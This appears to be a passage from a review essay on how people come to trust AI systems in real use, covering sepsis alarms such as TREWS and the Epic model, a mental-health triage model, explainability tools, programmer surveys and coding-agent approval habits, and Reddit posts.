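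If the questionnaire is called a measure of trust, the correlation seems to show that an attitude affects behaviour, because people who trust a system follow its advice more often. If it is called a measure of intention to rely, the correlation shows that people who say they would rely on a system do so, which is closer to a check that they answered sincerely. Reporting the six statements about the system separately from the four about depending on it would help to distinguish these interpretations.

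Both versions also report figures that are hard to reconcile. The correlation between the questionnaire score and the use of the AI system's verdicts is negative within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35) but positive overall (0.425). The groups had similar average scores and used the verdicts about equally often, so three negative correlations could hardly combine into a positive one. The negative figures would fit the correlation between the questionnaire score and the use of the documents, which was −0.29 overall, so they may be mislabelled.

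The change of name could also affect later research. To find their 90 studies, Atf and Lewis searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "trust" and "explainability". A similar search in future might miss these 208 people if their answers are reported as "subjective reliance" instead of "trust".

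## Trust in AI systems in use

At work, people use an AI system for months, see some of its mistakes and hear what colleagues think of it. A short experiment includes little of this. Researchers have studied trust in AI at work through interviews, observation, usage records and surveys. These methods show how people come to trust a system, but rarely whether that trust is justified.

### A sepsis alarm that hospital staff trusted

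TREWS is a machine-learning system that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when someone seems to be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed US hospital. The interviews took place between October 2018 and April 2019.

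None of the 20 fully understood the machine learning. Some wrongly believed that TREWS checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alarm had done. A star on the screen marked the most important measurements behind each alert, but staff had little time to explore such details. They said knowing the logic behind an alert would not change their decisions.

They came to trust TREWS in other ways. They watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, and many used it because a colleague or department head recommended it or because they had seen how the developers tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether it had been tested on patients like those in the doctor's own department. Staff could also question the developers and ask for changes.

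*Interpretable* applies here in only one sense. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes interpretability as arising when a user's mental model of how a system will behave matches what it does. In that sense, TREWS became more interpretable to the staff as they used it, although they still couldn't follow its computation.

The staff's trust seems to have been largely deserved. In two years of data from five hospitals, TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Staff evaluated 89% of its alerts, and 38% of those turned out to be sepsis, so most were false alarms. But Henry and colleagues cite evaluations of rules like the old alarm's in which fewer than 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes", and it deserved more trust in that role than it would have for making the diagnosis.

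*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. Clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

Another widely used alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, did much worse. These figures come from different hospitals and studies, so the comparison is rough.

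| | TREWS | Epic Sepsis Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 82% | 33% in an independent test |
| Alerts that were right | 38% of those staff evaluated | 12% in an independent test |
| Response of staff | Evaluated 89% of alerts | Acknowledged 13% of alerts at one health system in 2023 |

The Epic model had appeared to perform much better. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), it reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. Much of this apparent skill came from detecting signs that clinicians were already concerned. The figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

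Staff who ignored most of the system's alerts were right to doubt it, though they may have missed some real cases. Mirugwe attributes the low response partly to their workload.

Doctors can also let someone else judge a system. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes a hospital that used a third alarm, Sepsis Watch. Specialist nurses there monitored the model and passed on their assessments to emergency doctors, who had to trust the nurses as well as the model.

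### Psychologists who agreed with a model

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, observed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model on four invented patients. The model used questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments, such as treatment for depression or panic disorder, suited each patient. It also showed how certain each prediction was and which answers counted for and against it.

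The explanations were sometimes useful. One fictional patient feared bridges and heights but had low questionnaire totals, and several psychologists overlooked that he had answered "yes" to a question about having a phobia. The model's output drew their attention to this answer, and they could check it in his record.

All five said they generally trusted the model, although Kelly and colleagues had shown them no data on how often it was right. They would use it to send clear cases on to an interview, but not to make a diagnosis. One also objected to letting it reject anyone.

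Another psychologist trusted the model more after using it, "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that they might both be wrong. This is a serious problem because the developers had trained the model on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists, so it had probably learned any bad habits they shared.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the explanations were essential to the psychologists' trust, but the hospital staff in Henry and colleagues' study hardly used the explanations they had. The evidence on clinicians more broadly is also mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviews ten studies, found by screening 778 articles, that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and could raise or lower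 it in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one of the three without a clear effect involved only two doctors.

In one of the ten studies, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot wrong recommendations. In another, clinicians skipped the explanations or looked to them to confirm what they already thought.

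### Explanations that mostly serve engineers

Many explanations never reach the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Engineers were the main readers of explanations, which they used to find faults in a model before release. Some users did see explanations, including loan officers who were shown which inputs mattered most to a model that predicted repayment.

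Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to users. The explanations often contradicted what experts believed, partly because models had picked up coincidental patterns in the data. Some took too long to compute, and others risked exposing private data. Some organisations had an expert review explanations before users saw them. If the expert removes those that look wrong, users may trust the model more than they should.

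The engineers may not understand the explanations either. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a model trained on it and one of two popular tools for interpreting models. The researchers had planted six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, which imitates a common way of filling in missing data. The tool's chart then showed a spike at 38.

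Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong with the ages. One saw the spike, could not explain it and still decided that it "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs seemed to matter most. They had less confidence in the model than the others, but rated it about as ready for use. Fewer than 6% of participants could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant.

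People who read the charts more accurately or had more experience with machine learning tended to rate the model as less ready. This is a correlation, but people who understood more may have seen more reasons for doubt. The participants worked on a supplied dataset and might have taken more care with a model that their own employer planned to release.

### Programmers who doubt AI but use it

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. In 2025, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 33% trusted the tools' accuracy and 66% complained of answers that were almost right.

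About 78% of respondents used AI tools at least occasionally. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% used tools they distrusted. This can be reasonable, because a programmer can often run code to see whether it works, which is enough if her tests would catch the mistakes that matter.

These percentages may not hold for programmers in general because respondents choose to take part, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes. The number of responses also fell from nearly 50,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), so year-to-year changes in the percentages may partly reflect who answered.

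Usage records show how people act, regardless of what they say about trust. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The share rises above 40% among users with 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's study.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic interpreted this as "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledged that users may simply be adjusting the settings to their taste. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's trust had grown.

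Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may still be supervising the agent, but by watching for trouble instead of checking each step in advance.

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which warns that reviewing them can become a habit. This seems plausible for people who use the tool 20 hours a week, the average that Anthropic's economic researchers report.

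The approval rate alone can't show how careful people are. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97%. A careless user who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the harmful requests.

Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without interruption, the default on several plans. Anthropic says this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. A user may now let the agent run without approvals because they trust it or because they never looked at the settings.

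### What people write on Reddit

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examined trust among the wider public, using 230,576 posts written on 39 Reddit forums between November 2022 and June 2025. A language model classified 31% of the posts as expressing trust in generative AI, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both. Personal experience was by far the most common reason for either attitude.

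The small lead for trust is doubtful. The researchers also paid people to label a sample of posts, and in the 2,227 posts on which most labellers agreed, distrust was more common than trust, at 44% to 36%. The finding that few posts express mixed feelings is weak too, because the model correctly classified only 15% of the posts that people had labelled as expressing both trust and distrust.

The labels also cover more than trust. In one post labelled "trust", a student is pleased with a physics cheat sheet that ChatGPT made, and in one labelled "distrust", a user complains that GPT-4 is slow and keeps failing. These posts show whether people are satisfied, but not whether they would depend on the system when something was at risk. Most of the forums are about AI, so their members probably know and care more about it than the average person does.

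### Why these studies seldom isolate causes

When the hospital introduced TREWS, it also switched off an alarm that staff found irritating, held training sessions and let staff influence the design. Any of these changes could have increased trust. Henry and colleagues asked people what had increased their trust, but people don't always know why they trust something. They interviewed only people who had used TREWS for six months, and they may have liked it more than others did.

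Comparing hospitals doesn't solve the problem. Mirugwe thinks TREWS did better than the Epic model largely because clinicians helped design it from the start, but the two systems also differ in their training data, what they predict and the support they received.

A hospital could learn more by introducing a system in stages. TREWS ran only in the emergency department for its first few months, before the other wards received it. If a hospital chose at random which wards saw explanations and which saw test results, it could compare how their staff responded to correct and false alerts. The comparison would still be imperfect, because nurses and doctors talk to colleagues on other wards, and colleagues' recommendations are also a source of trust.

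### Which routes lead to deserved trust

| Route to trust | Example | Evidence that the trust was deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Hospital staff watched TREWS for months | Yes, but from studies of many patients |
| Colleagues and reputation | A department head recommended TREWS; data scientists trusted popular tools | Yes for TREWS; the data scientists misread the tools |
| Evidence people can check | Staff examined patients after an alert | Some, when checking is quick and people do it |
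| Disclosure of failures | Few examples in these studies | None |
| Independent assessment | Researchers tested the Epic model | It showed that trust was not deserved |

A user's own experience with an AI agent is useful for judging the risk of common mistakes but poor for judging the risk of rare ones. A programmer who has had no serious accident in 750 sessions with a coding agent can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 250 per session, assuming that neither the agent nor her work has changed. That level of risk may be acceptable for a typing error but not for deleting a company's customer records.

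A colleague's recommendation is only as reliable as the reasons behind it. Staff who trusted TREWS because a department head endorsed it could benefit from studies they had never read. The data scientists relied on popularity in much the same way, but a tool can be popular even when few of its users understand its charts.

TREWS alerts were easy to check because the developers, at the request of staff, delayed them until there were signs that a clinician could verify. However, earlier alerts might have allowed earlier treatment. Clinicians said that clinical trials, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after they had dismissed an alert, might persuade them to act before symptoms appeared.

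Disclosing failures has the least evidence to support it, and it may reduce trust in an honest organisation. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of 157 people in which a human adviser's visible mistakes reduced trust in the adviser even after they had been corrected. An AI system that corrected the mistakes gained no trust.

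Independent assessment can reveal problems that users would struggle to see, such as the Epic model's failure to raise an alert for many patients with sepsis. But that assessment came after hospitals had widely adopted the model. The favourable evidence on TREWS is less independent, because Henry helped to develop the method behind it and also took part in the study of its effect on patients.

A hospital that buys an officially approved AI device still needs such tests to find out how well the device works on its own patients. Mirugwe reports that US regulators cleared 96.4% of AI medical devices without evidence from clinical trials. Of the 950 devices authorised by November 2024, 60 were later recalled, mostly because of diagnostic errors.
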